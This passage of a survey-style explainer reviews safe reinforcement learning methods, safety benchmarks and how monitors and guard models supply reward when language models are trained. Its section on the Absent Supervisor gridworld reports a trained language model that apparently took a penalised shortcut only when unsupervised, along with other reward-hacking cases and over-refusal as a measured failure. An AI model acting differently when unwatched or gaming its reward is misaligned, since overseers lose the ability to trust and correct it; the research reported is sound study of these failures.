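Ni and Kamgarpour allow for an agent that doesn't know the new task, but they assume it can practise beforehand in a simulator, where it can break rules freely. There, the program draws many tasks and keeps a smaller set of representatives, chosen so that nearly every task is close to one of them. For each representative, it learns a nearly optimal policy and records its expected reward and cost. It also learns a single policy that is safe on all of them.

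In the real world, the program picks the candidate with the highest predicted reward. At the start of each attempt, it chooses that candidate with probability α and the safe policy otherwise, then uses the chosen policy throughout the attempt. It compares the average reward and cost so far with the predictions for this mixture of policies. If they differ by more than chance can explain, the candidate belongs to a different task and the program discards it. Otherwise, it raises α until the candidate runs nearly every time.

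For example, a robot may be limited to 0.05 falls per trip on a lava floor where either one move in twenty or one in a hundred slips. The detour is safe on both floors, with at most 0.008 falls per trip. The edge route suits the milder floor, where it leads to 0.03 falls per trip, but on the worse floor it leads to 0.143. Until the floor is identified, the program has to allow for the edge route causing a fall on every trip. Even then, the average stays within the limit if α, the share of trips on the edge route, is at most 4%, so the robot starts at about that rate. On the milder floor, the record will match the prediction and α can grow. On the worse floor, the program will eventually discard the edge route.

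Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every mixture the agent uses on the new task stays within the cost limit. They call this "safe exploration", but the guarantee is weaker than that name suggests. It limits only the expected cost, which is also averaged over whether the program picks the candidate, so the robot can still fall in on a trip when it does.

They also calculate how much experience the agent needs. To come within ε of the best return, it needs about

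$$\frac{C}{\xi^2 \varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^5}$$

samples from the new task, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here ξ is the margin by which the safe policy stays within the limit on every task, and $C$ is the number of representatives needed to cover nearly all of the family. A matching lower bound shows that for some families of tasks no algorithm can do substantially better, even one that can try any action in any state at will. A narrower margin therefore makes learning slower for any method. If ξ halves, the number of samples at least quadruples.

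The best comparable method without a training phase needs a number of samples that grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For a grid of 49 cells and four moves, that factor is 9,604. With training, $C$ replaces this factor, so practice helps if $C$ is much smaller, which depends on how many things can vary between tasks. The proof also requires the representatives to be very close together. With γ = 0.9 and a margin of 1, a new task's transition probabilities may differ from those of the nearest representative by only about 0.00065. Covering every slip rate from 0 to 50% would take nearly 400 representative floors, and a second unknown of the same kind would raise that to around 150,000. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that training offers little benefit when the tasks are spread evenly over many dimensions.

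In the experiment, a robot crosses a 7-by-7 grid with two columns of unsafe cells. The only unknown is the probability of a random move, which varies from task to task but is usually near 0.3. The best route is a shortcut between the unsafe cells when random moves are rare, and the edge of the grid when they are common. On ten test tasks, all four methods stayed within the safety limit, and the new method lost roughly half as much reward while learning as the best of the other three. All four started from the same safe policy, which was easy to find here because a policy that is safe with the most random moves is also safe with fewer.

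For many tasks, no such ordering exists. Standing still is often safe in every task, although it earns no reward, but it doesn't work for an aircraft or a car on a motorway. If the left door is deadly in one task and the right door in another, and the agent must choose immediately, no policy is safe in both tasks and neither guarantee applies.

### A shield that loosens as the agent learns

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that blocks every action that has not been proved safe, instead of limiting the average cost. The shield's strictness depends on what the agent has learned so far. An expert writes a model of the environment that leaves some quantities unknown, such as how well a train brakes, then proves with computer assistance that the shield is safe whenever the bounds on those unknowns are correct. The agent can tighten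 the bounds during use.

Suppose an agent driving a train at 20 metres per second proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s² for one second. The train would cover 20.5 metres in that second and reach 21 metres per second. A train braking at rate $b$ from speed $v$ needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop. If the guaranteed braking rate is only 0.5 m/s², stopping would take another 441 metres, so the shield permits the acceleration only if there are at least 461.5 metres of track ahead. If the guaranteed rate were 0.8 m/s², about 296 metres would be enough.

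To tighten the bound, the train measures its own braking. Each measurement has a random error, so any new bound could be wrong. The agent therefore has a *safety budget*, which is the total probability of failure that the designer will tolerate. Each new bound uses up part of it. Suppose each measurement has a standard error of 0.1 m/s² and the agent uses a budget of one in ten million on one bound. It then has to subtract 5.2 standard errors from what it measured. A single reading of 0.9 supports a bound of only 0.38, which is worse than the 0.5 it started with. Averaging 25 readings reduces the standard error to 0.02, so an average of 0.9 supports a bound of about 0.8.

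In this example, reducing the error budget for a bound matters less than reducing the data. Using a tenth of the budget instead of all of it raises the amount subtracted only from 5.2 to 5.6 standard errors. But the agent must not reuse a measurement, and it must decide which measurements to combine before seeing their values. Otherwise it could measure many times and keep only the most favourable results. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stay fixed, but the agent can keep learning its task with the last version of the shield in place.

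Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the budget, both while the agent learns and afterwards. When it trains across many environments, each episode gets a fresh budget and the risks add up. With a budget of one in ten million, 4,000 episodes carry a total risk of at most 0.04%.

They compared three versions of each agent. One had no shield, one had the adaptive shield, and one had the same shield with its bounds fixed at their initial values.

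| Test | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 |
| Train on varied, uneven tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 |
| Train on varied, smoother tracks | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 |

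Neither shield allowed any crashes during or after training, while the unshielded aircraft still crashed 25 times in 10,000 steps after training. The fixed shield reduced return much more than the adaptive one. With the fixed shield, the robot never learned to cross the river because it could not learn where the bridge was. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and move along the bank until the bridge came into view.

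The result of zero violations depends on the expert's model of the environment. The proof covers only environments that match this model, including its assumed distribution of measurement errors. For example, if the expert treats the brakes as unknown but assumes the rails are always dry, brake tests on dry track will never widen the shield's margin for ice.

### Slowing down until the floor is known

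Expert models are hard to write for a robot with many joints. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) instead has the agent learn to judge safety from a monitor that reports only whether each state it visits is safe. The agent's judgement depends on both the physical state and its *belief*, the probability it gives to each possible task. For example, a spot on the floor can be safe enough for an agent that knows the floor is dry but too dangerous for one that doesn't.

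The *safety value* of an action is the probability of never breaking the rule if the agent takes the action now and behaves as safely as possible from then on. For a safe physical state $x$ and a belief $b$, it satisfies

$$Q(x, b, a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid x, b, a)\, V(x', b')$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes next, $x'$ and $b'$ are the new state and the updated belief, and $V$ is the value of the safest action there. In an unsafe state the value is 0. A filter uses these values to replace any action whose safety value is below a threshold with the safest one available.

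Imagine a robot on a long route beside a drop. It drives each stretch fast or slowly and doesn't know whether the floor is slippery. On a dry floor its wheels never slip. On a slippery one they slip on 80% of stretches, which is harmless at low speed, but at high speed one slip in four takes the robot over the edge. So a fast stretch on a slippery floor ends in a fall 20% of the time, and driving slowly is always safe. If the robot believes the floor is slippery with probability $b$, a fast stretch has a safety value of

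$$(1-b)\times 1 + b \times 0.8 = 1 - 0.2\,b$$

The belief changes with each observation, by Bayes' rule. If the robot starts at 50% and drives a slow stretch without slipping, the new belief is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.17$$

With a threshold of 0.95, the filter permits high speed only when $b$ is at most 25%.

| What the robot has seen | Belief that the floor is slippery | Safety value of driving fast | Fast allowed? |
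|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 0.90 | No |
| One slow stretch, no slip | 17% | 0.97 | Yes |
| Two slow stretches, no slip | 4% | 0.99 | Yes |
| A slip | 100% | 0.80 | No |

The robot begins slowly, speeds up if the first stretch goes well, and slows down for good once it notices a slip. If it drove fast from the start and slowed down only after a harmless slip, it would go over the edge 12.5% of the time. Driving the first stretch slowly lowers that to 2.5%. A robot that always assumed the worst would never fall, but it would always drive slowly, even on dry floors.

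Learning these values directly is difficult, because repeatedly applying the equation for "never" doesn't steadily bring a learner's estimates closer to the right answer. Li and colleagues therefore treat the episode as if it ended after each step with a small fixed probability, $1-\gamma_h$, and estimate the chance of staying safe until then. This separates safety from the task reward, so collecting a tempting item can't make up for a violation. But it brings back the problem of late violations. With $\gamma_h = 0.9$, the policy that is certain to break the rule after 40 safe steps again scores higher than the one with a 10% chance of an immediate violation. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, it scores lower, as it should. Li and colleagues prove that each policy's discounted value approaches the true one as $\gamma_h$ approaches 1, but a designer can't tell from this proof how close to 1 $\gamma_h$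 needs to be.

The theory also assumes an exact belief, which is usually impossible to compute. In practice, one neural network summarises the agent's experience and others estimate the safety values. These estimates have no theoretical guarantee, and early in training the networks have learned too little for the filter to protect the agent.

The tests used a simulated two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah. In one test, it had to run forwards or backwards. In the other, it had to match an unknown target speed between 0 and 3 while staying below 1.5. A standard meta-learning method earned high returns but committed many violations. Adding a cost limit reduced the violations, but not to near zero. The new method kept violations near zero on the test tasks and achieved a competitive return.

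These results support the safety filter more than they support the use of a belief about the task. In both tests, only the reward differs between tasks. The speed limit, the robot's body and the ground stay the same, so whether a speed is safe doesn't depend on the task, and an agent with no belief about the task could in principle compute the same safety values. A floor that is sometimes slippery would have been a better test of the belief. Li and colleagues also averaged over only three training runs.

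### Learning from the record of earlier attempts

An agent can also adapt without changing its network. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) feed the network a record of everything that has happened so far in the new task, including the cost of each step. After pretraining on many tasks, the network can use that record to behave differently on the next attempt. It also receives the remaining cost budget as an input, so a user can make it more or less cautious without retraining.

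SCARED, the training method of Moeini and colleagues, applies the cost limit to each attempt separately, including the first, when the agent has no record of earlier attempts. It penalizes only the excess over the limit. If three attempts cost 9, 6 and 3 against a limit of 5, the excesses are 4, 1 and 0, so the safe third attempt can't make up for the others. SCARED then raises the penalty in proportion to the worst excess. They prove that the policies this process can settle on are exactly the best ones within the limit.

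The proof covers the training objective and assumes that the program can find the best policy at each stage. It does not guarantee safety on a task unlike those in pretraining, which is the case the researchers most want to handle. In their tests, which included goals and obstacles in unfamiliar arrangements, SCARED outperformed several alternatives, including Xu and Zhu's method and MAML with a penalty on cost. Costs fell as the record grew, so earlier attempts were more dangerous than later ones.

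### Keeping the old task safe

Adaptation can also damage what the agent already knew, as when a PSL agent unlearns its caution about creepers while learning about lava. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) prevents this by computing a region around the old parameters in which every policy is provably safe on the old task. The region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. After every learning step on the new task, the program moves any parameter outside its limits back to the nearest limit.

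The designer has to list the unsafe actions in each state of the old task, but doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. In two small gridworlds, the agent stayed safe on the old task throughout adaptation. A common alternative penalises changes to important parameters. Agents trained that way lost the safe behaviour, because a strong enough reward on the new task can outweigh the penalty.

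The guarantee applies to an agent that always takes its top-rated action, so it doesn't cover random exploration. It also doesn't cover hazards that exist only in the new task. Anisimov and colleagues count an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to harm in the next step. On the slippery lava floor, that rules out every action in the cells above the lava, so no policy qualifies as safe.

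### What each method requires

| Method | What the monitor must report | When safety holds | What the designer needs in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khattar and colleagues | Cost of each step | On average over tasks | Similar tasks |
| Meta-CPO | Cost of each step | At the end of adaptation, in expectation | A family of training tasks |
| Xu and Zhu | Cost of each step | Throughout adaptation, in expectation | A policy safe on all tasks, and accurate advantages for the new one |
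| Ni and Kamgarpour | Cost of each attempt | Throughout adaptation, in expectation, but not in training | A simulator, and a policy safe on all tasks with a margin |
| Feng and colleagues | Whether an action is provably safe under the current bounds | In training and adaptation, except with a small chosen probability | A correct physical model with named unknowns |
| Li and colleagues | Whether each state is safe | Nearly always in adaptation, in tests only | Training tasks that resemble the new one |
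| Moeini and colleagues | Cost of each step | The aim is every attempt, in expectation, with no guarantee on new tasks | A wide range of training tasks |
| Anisimov and colleagues | Unsafe actions in each state of the old task | On the old task only, at every update | A safe policy for the old task |
| PSL | Whether the safeguard is in a rejecting state | No guarantee at any stage | A safeguard, and which rule applies |

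PSL does not protect an agent the first time it meets a new hazard. The train tests of Feng and colleagues give an idea of the consequences, because their agent without a shield was penalized for overshooting the station, much as a PSL agent would be. It overshot about a hundred times in training and almost never afterwards. On the uneven tracks it also achieved a return of 10.0, compared with 9.1 for the agent with the adaptive shield. In a simulator, these results are worth the overshoots during training.

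PSL's main advantage over the other methods is that it needs no physical model, no prior policy that is safe on every task, and no large family of training tasks (see the last column of the table). It also handles rules that depend on the past, whereas most of the other methods attach a cost to the current state and action. A designer could easily extend those methods to such rules by running them on the combined process and assigning a cost whenever the safeguard enters a rejecting state.

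PSL's progression would supply the safe policy that Ni and Kamgarpour require. Its later safeguards only lift prohibitions, so a policy that avoids all lava and creepers obeys all of them. Random moves would still cause an occasional violation, so the cost limit would have to be above zero. Under a new safeguard, the agent could start from that cautious policy and mix in bolder ones as its safety record allowed.

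## What do tests in simulated worlds show?

PSL has no safety guarantee at any stage, so the case for it rests on experiments. At least four results matter in an experiment on safe learning: the return of the finished policy, the violations that policy still commits, the violations during training, and the experience the agent needs on a new task. In this invented example of a delivery robot, the ranking of two methods depends on the measure:

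| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the finished policy | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Length of training | 100,000 trips | 5,000 trips |
| Violations during training | 400 | 50 |
| Violations per 1,000 training trips | 4 | 10 |
| Violations per 1,000 trips afterwards | 1 | 6 |
| Trips needed to learn a new rule | 2,000 | 4,000 |

B has the higher return and far fewer total violations in training. A has the lower rate of violations, both in training and afterwards, and learns new rules faster. B causes less harm if the robot makes fewer than 70,000 trips, and A causes less if it makes more. At 70,000 trips, each has committed 470 violations in total.

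Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend reporting the *cost rate*, the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. It covers all of training and allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They admit that a much longer run can offset a bad start in the average, which is why A has the lower rate despite eight times as many violations. They also rank any agent that ends up over the cost limit below any agent that keeps to it. With a limit of 5 violations per 1,000 trips, A therefore beats B whatever their returns. With a limit of 10, both pass and neither beats the other, because B has the better return and A has the better cost rate.

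### PSL in a gridworld and in Doom

Omi and colleagues tested PSL in two games against three other ways of training. One agent learned without a safeguard. Another used intrinsic fear, a method that penalises states close to a past disaster. A third trained under the final safeguard from the start, which Omi and colleagues call "zero-shot", although the agent gets a full course of training. They ran each method ten times and report the results as curves, without a table.

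In Omi and colleagues' gridworld, PSL's return was competitive with the standard agent's. Agents with intrinsic fear earned less. Agents under the final safeguard alone also earned less, because they did not explore the most rewarding parts of the map. PSL agents committed fewer violations than agents under the final safeguard alone, while the standard and intrinsic-fear agents committed orders of magnitude more.

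The other game was ViZDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. The agent sees only raw first-person images, never the whole map. Lava is forbidden until the agent has picked up a shield, and opening the door to an enemy is forbidden until it has both a shield and a weapon. PSL matched the standard agent's return and had the fewest violations of the four methods. In this game, the larger penalty reduced violations during training without changing the final reward.

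The task reward in Doom probably helped, because agents earn points for picking up items as well as for damaging the enemy. This encourages them to collect the shield and the weapon even if they have learned nothing about the safeguard. A game that gave no points for these items would be a harder test.

### How intrinsic fear works

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) starts from the problem that neural networks forget. A common type of agent learns from a memory of recent steps. Once it has learned to avoid a disaster, examples of it drop out of that memory, the network gradually forgets them, and the agent has to repeat the disaster to relearn how to avoid it. A large penalty doesn't solve this, because the penalised steps drop out too.

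Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability F(s) that state s will lead to a disaster within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each disaster, the program stores the states just before it in a permanent "danger" memory and the earlier states of that episode in a "safe" one. It trains the fear model on equal numbers from both, so disasters stay in the training data however rare they become. When the agent updates its estimate of the value of an action that leads to state s′, the program subtracts a penalty λF(s′), where the fear factor λ sets its strength.

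In one test, a player earns more reward the higher it climbs on a hill but dies if it steps over the edge. Ordinary agents kept dying periodically throughout training, while agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Intrinsic fear raised the reward in three Atari games, but in Seaquest the agents lost lives about as often as they did without it. Lipton and colleagues suspect that those agents were sacrificing lives to score more points.

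How well the method works depends on its settings. On Cartpole, the pole-balancing task, a short fear radius gave erratic results. In the bad runs, the fear model reacted only five moves before the pole fell, too late to prevent the fall, so the team raised the radius to 20. Omi and colleagues don't report which radius or factor they used.

Their gridworld also suits the method poorly. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the best policy is in dangerous states with probability at most ε, fear lowers average reward by at most λε, so the loss is small when such visits are rare. In PSL's gridworld, a good policy walks into lava on purpose once the rule permits it. A fear model whose only input is the agent's position can't distinguish a permitted crossing from a forbidden one, so it will discourage both. It would also need the safeguard's state, and the paper doesn't specify whether the model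 had it.

### How fair is the comparison?

The standard agent is a weak baseline for comparing safety. In Doom, it learned from the game engine's own reward, which doesn't include the safeguard's penalty. It was never given the rules, so its violations show only that the task reward doesn't produce safe behaviour by itself.

Training under the final safeguard alone is a much better control, since that agent has the same monitor as PSL and lacks only the earlier stages. PSL's advantage over it is the best evidence in the paper that the progression helps. That evidence would be stronger if the paper stated whether the control agent got the same total number of steps as PSL, which trains under five safeguards in the gridworld, and whether PSL's violation count includes the four earlier rules. If the count began with the final safeguard, it would leave out the falls from which the agent learned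 to avoid lava.

Omi and colleagues rate twelve other approaches, including constrained optimisation and a form of shielding, on properties such as safe exploration and scalability, but they test none of the twelve in their experiments. This matters most for constrained optimisation, because they criticise such methods for allowing violations during training but don't measure how many occur. The experiments also include no other meta-learning method. A shield would have been a natural comparison in the gridworld, where a program can work out the risk of every move. It would have been harder to build in Doom. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists lower scalability as the trade-off for a shield's formal guarantees.

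Omi and colleagues also claim that a trained agent can adapt to a new specification "using only a small number of training samples". Safeguard 3 is the new specification in the gridworld, but they don't report how many steps agents needed to learn it with and without the earlier stages. They also tried PSL on changed layouts of both games. In the gridworld it reached its objectives "more efficiently", and in Doom it reached the maximum return with fewer violations. They give no numbers for these results and don't make clear whether the agent carried its policy over to the new map or trained there from scratch.

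### A score the agent cannot see

Shared test suites avoid some of these problems by giving every method the same worlds and measures. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes DeepMind's suite, which scores each agent twice. The agent learns from a visible reward, and a hidden *performance function* measures how well it does what the designers wanted. In one world, a box blocks the way to the goal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that an agent scores 45 visible points and 35 hidden ones for getting the box permanently stuck in a corner, and 43 of each for making a small detour and pushing the box sideways.

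The hidden score lets this suite detect a bad specification. If a test measures safety only by the rule the agent trained on, an agent that follows a flawed rule perfectly gets full marks.

In 2017, two standard agents earned high visible rewards in four of these worlds but did badly on the hidden score. In another world, which tests whether an agent can cope with change, the gap in a lake of lava moves by one cell after training. The agents' average returns fell to −72.5 and −78.5, and some ran straight at the lava. Both agents also learned to cross an island, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. The reward monitors were later tested on the same water.

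In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the suite into text and gave it to language models. The prompts show the grid and list the possible moves but don't explain the goal, the rewards or the dangers. In the Absent Supervisor world, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a 30-point punishment in the original version. A supervisor is present in half of all episodes, and the agent can see whether one is there. The agent receives the punishment only when the supervisor is present, but the hidden score always subtracts the 30 points.

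OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 visible points and 13.4 hidden ones. An agent that ignores the supervisor would produce almost exactly this gap, because it loses 30 hidden points in the half of the episodes without one, or 15 on average. Çağatan and Zhao report that the models took the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was there. They treat such gaps as a sign that models exploit the reward, but ignoring the supervisor is a simpler explanation here, and the model had no way of knowing that the tile was bad.

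The models they trained with reinforcement learning are more worrying. Two of three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model ended at about 25 visible and 10 hidden points, which again fits always taking the shortcut. A 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. Reaching the goal is worth 50 points, so an agent that always takes the shortcut must average less than 35 visible points. The larger model must therefore have learned to avoid the shortcut when supervised and take it when not. The gap between visible and hidden points is 15 for both models by Çağatan and Zhao's rounded figures, although they write that it narrows at the larger size. The gap alone doesn't distinguish a model that always takes the shortcut from one that takes it only when unsupervised.

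A high hidden score can also mislead. In another world, a tile on the way to the goal may switch the agent off, and a safe agent doesn't try to prevent this. The open-weight model Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 hidden points, about the maximum, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect.

A penalty for wasted time can backfire, as it did in Island Navigation. Smaller trained models learned to head for the water, because drowning ends the episode and stops the loss of one point per step. In one of the 14-billion-parameter runs, the model learned to reach the goal instead. Çağatan and Zhao also tried prompts that encourage exploration, a longer memory, finer-grained credit for single steps and more randomness, but none of these fixed the failures.

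### Robots among hazards

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite for measuring whether agents stay within safety limits while they are learning. Three simulated robots, one with four legs, move to goals, press buttons or push boxes. Each step in a dangerous area, or in contact with a fragile vase or a moving obstacle, normally adds 1 to the cost. The layout changes in every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising one safe path. Because the costs depend on the current moment, the standard tasks don't test rules that depend on earlier events, such as PSL's rule about wood and lava.

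*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the suite and compared 16 algorithms. On six tasks where robots must run without exceeding a speed limit, an agent with an adjustable penalty for violations (PPO-Lag) had 98% fewer violations than an unconstrained agent and earned 45% less reward. Navigation was harder. By the paper's figures, PPO-Lag kept violations within the allowed limit on 14 of 20 tasks, and CPO, which recalculates the trade-off at every update, did so on 8.

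Some of the agents that met the cost limit hardly learned the task. When a car-like robot had to press buttons, PPO-Lag kept its cost below half the limit but earned only 1% of the unconstrained agent's reward. Results also depend on the implementation. On the same task, FOCOPS had 1.2 times the permitted cost in Ji and colleagues' version and 6 times in the original, which also earned far more reward. A new method can therefore look better or worse depending on which implementation of an existing method it is compared with.

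More recent methods, including the learned penalty of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, have made progress. In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) make a policy safer in small steps instead of forcing it within the limits at once. This keeps training more stable early on, when the agent doesn't yet know where the limits are. They prove that this process converges to safe policies, and even their simplest version matched or beat carefully tuned competing methods.

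### Doom with a cost limit

In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built six tasks, each with three levels of difficulty, on ViZDoom, the platform that Omi and colleagues used. They trained every agent five times, for 500 million steps each time. Three of their results, listed below, bear directly on penalties. Each entry gives the return, then the cost. The cost limits are about 50, 5 and 5.

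| Task | Cost ignored | Fixed penalty | Adjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting weapons, easiest level | 9.7 / 109 | 5.5 / 3.7 | 9.0 / 50 |
| Shooting targets near bystanders, easiest level | 78.6 / 41 | 68.7 / 24 | 43.3 / 5.0 |
| Collecting health items, hardest level | 53.2 / 68 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 13.5 / 5.1 |

With the fixed penalty, agents were too cautious about weapons, hit far too many bystanders, and learned to do almost nothing on the hardest level. PPOPID instead adjusts the penalty, much as cruise control adjusts a car's throttle to hold its speed. It met the limits more consistently than any other method in the study. Ray and colleagues had objected to fixed penalties because a designer cannot check before training which penalty will produce the required level of safety.

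*HASARD* also includes a test that the PSL paper lacks, comparing an agent trained for 100 million steps on each level in turn with one trained for 300 million steps on the hardest level alone. With the same total experience, the first agent received nearly three times as much reward when collecting health items (18.8 against 6.7) and a third more when shooting targets. Its costs were almost the same as the second agent's in the shooting task but higher in the health-item task (4.9 against 3.9).

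This supports the idea that an easy start helps a cautious agent explore. It is only indirect support for PSL, because the levels change the task's difficulty while PSL changes the rule. The comparison also covers costs at the end of training, so it doesn't show whether the progression prevented any accidents during training.

### Outside the simulator

Leike and colleagues describe their gridworlds as minimal safety checks. An algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a simple world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. A good score is weaker evidence, because an algorithm can pass the tests and still be unsafe.

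Even within one simulator, a clean record is limited evidence that an agent is safe. If an agent completes n independent trips without a violation, the true risk per trip could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After ten thousand clean trips, for example, the risk could still be three in ten thousand. It takes about three million clean trips to show that the risk is below one in a million, and the result applies only to conditions like those in the test. The agents that ran into the lava after it had moved by one cell had trained for a million steps.

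Simulators also leave out difficulties that real machines face. Tomilin and colleagues note that Doom lacks detailed physics, and that an agent trained in it would need considerable adaptation to work in real settings. Vision is another difficulty. In one of their tasks, replacing the raw image with one that coloured every object by its true type raised the agent's reward by 21%. The game engine supplies those types without error, but a robot has to infer them from its cameras.

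Ray and colleagues expect simulators to fall short, especially when AI systems interact with people, and think this will push training into the real world. A method like PSL would then have to be judged by how many violations it prevents from the first step on.

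## How do monitors supply reward when language models are trained?

When the agent is a language model, its state is the conversation so far, and its action is a piece of text or a tool call, such as running a program, opening a file or sending an email. The rule it must follow is usually a policy in ordinary language, such as "give no instructions for making weapons". Checking such a rule requires interpreting text, so the monitor is usually another language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the agent broke the rule.

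Two earlier difficulties are less serious for language models. During training, a harmful answer goes to the monitor and not to a user, so violations in training matter much less than those of the finished model. The reward also usually comes once, for the whole answer, so a late violation lowers it as much as an early one. But a language model can still be overcautious and avoid harmful answers by refusing every request, just as a gridworld agent can avoid lava by never leaving its starting cell.

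Researchers need at least three measurements. *Harmful compliance* is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. *Over-refusal* is the share of harmless requests it refuses because they look harmful. *General ability* is the model's score on ordinary tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. Safety training can lower this score.

### PSL's experiment with GPT-2

The third experiment by Omi and colleagues (2024) is now mostly of historical interest. They trained GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, to check Python code that opens a network connection. It had to output 1 if the code was safe to deploy and 0 if it was not. A second language model, prompted with the current rule and some examples, judged each answer and gave a reward of +10 if it was correct and −10 if it was wrong.

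The rules concern the port number and the address on which the program listens. An empty address makes it listen on all of the computer's network connections, and so does 0.0.0.0. Rule 1 allows any port and address. Rule 2 requires port 8080. Rule 3 also forbids the empty address and 0.0.0.0. The judge's prompts contain three pieces of code, and the rules classify them as follows:

| Code listens on | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
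|---|---|---|---|
| Port 3137, empty address | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Port 8080, empty address | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Port 8080, address 1.0.25.3 | Safe | Safe | Safe |

For the code with port 3137, the answer "1" earns +10 under rule 1 and −10 under rule 2. The rules relax in the two games but tighten here, so GPT-2 had to unlearn what it was first rewarded for. Under rule 1, it could earn the full reward by answering "1" every time. The first stage may have taught it little more than to answer with a single digit, although that is a real change for a model trained only to continue text.

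Omi and colleagues plot the mean reward during training. A model trained under rule 3 from the start failed to reach a meaningful reward, while the one trained under the three rules in turn made progress. The curve is hard to interpret because a high reward is easy to get under rule 1. They do not report the number of violations, and they did not test a rule absent from training or a larger model. A wrong answer in this task is a misclassification, not a harmful act, and a few lines of ordinary code could apply all three rules without error.

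### Turning a written policy into reward

OpenAI was meanwhile working with much longer policies. The usual method was to have annotators rank a model's answers and to train a reward model to predict their rankings. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the instructions were vague, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. Correcting this, or changing the policy, can require collecting the rankings again.

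Their alternative splits the policy into *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "contains judgmental language" or "complies with the request". A grader model estimates the probability that each one is true. The policy also determines which kind of answer is right for which request: a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal (for someone asking about methods of self-harm) or full compliance. The total reward is

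$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the $\phi_i$ are the grader's probabilities and some combinations of them, and the weights $w_i$ depend on the kind of answer the policy wants. A program fits the weights to artificial answers whose correct ranking follows from the policy.

Suppose the helpfulness model gives bomb-making instructions a score of 3 and any refusal a score of −1. Adding a weight of −6 for "complies" and −1 for "judgmental" lowers the instructions to −3 and a judgmental refusal to −2, while a polite refusal stays at −1. For harmless requests, "complies" has a positive weight, so the same grader also discourages over-refusal.

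Mu and colleagues combine safety and usefulness into one F1 score. Their method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human rankings and 95.8 for training on helpfulness alone, so the gain over no safety training is small on this measure. Training on human rankings scored lowest because it made the model refuse too much, not because it left the model less safe. The grader's quality also matters a great deal. On answers the researchers had labelled by hand, the smallest grader judged about 44% of the propositions correctly, which is worse than chance, and the largest about 94%.

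### Training with a guard model, step by step

A *guard model* is a language model trained specifically to classify text as safe or unsafe. Qwen (2025), the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, trained one called Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million labelled prompts and answers. It sorts text into "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial" (harmful in some contexts or under some policies), and it also reports whether an answer is a refusal. Qwen then used the version with 4 billion parameters to train a chat model of the same size, Qwen3-4B:

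1. The team took harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection that includes both plain requests and ones disguised to get past a model's defences (*jailbreaks*). The chat model answered each request eight times. The team dropped the requests for which all eight answers were safe or all eight unsafe, because identical verdicts give the model nothing to learn from.
2. In training, the chat model writes several answers to each remaining request. In "thinking" mode it writes out its reasoning first.
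3. The guard model judges both the reasoning and the answer.
4. Another model scores how helpful the answer is.
5. A program combines the verdict and the score into one reward.
6. The learning algorithm makes answers that scored above the average for their request more likely, and the others less likely.

Qwen tried two versions of step 5. The *guard-only* reward is 1 if the guard calls both reasoning and answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The *hybrid* reward uses the helpfulness score $h$:

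$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10, h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5, h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As in PSL, a violation replaces the task's reward with a penalty. Here are both rewards for two requests, with invented helpfulness scores:

| Request | Answer | Helpfulness | Guard-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I break into my neighbour's house? | Instructions | 3 | 0 | −10 |
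| | Refusal | −2 | 1 | −5 |
| | Advice on what to do if locked out of one's own home | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| How do I kill a Python process? | The right command | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| | Refusal | −3 | 1 | −5 |

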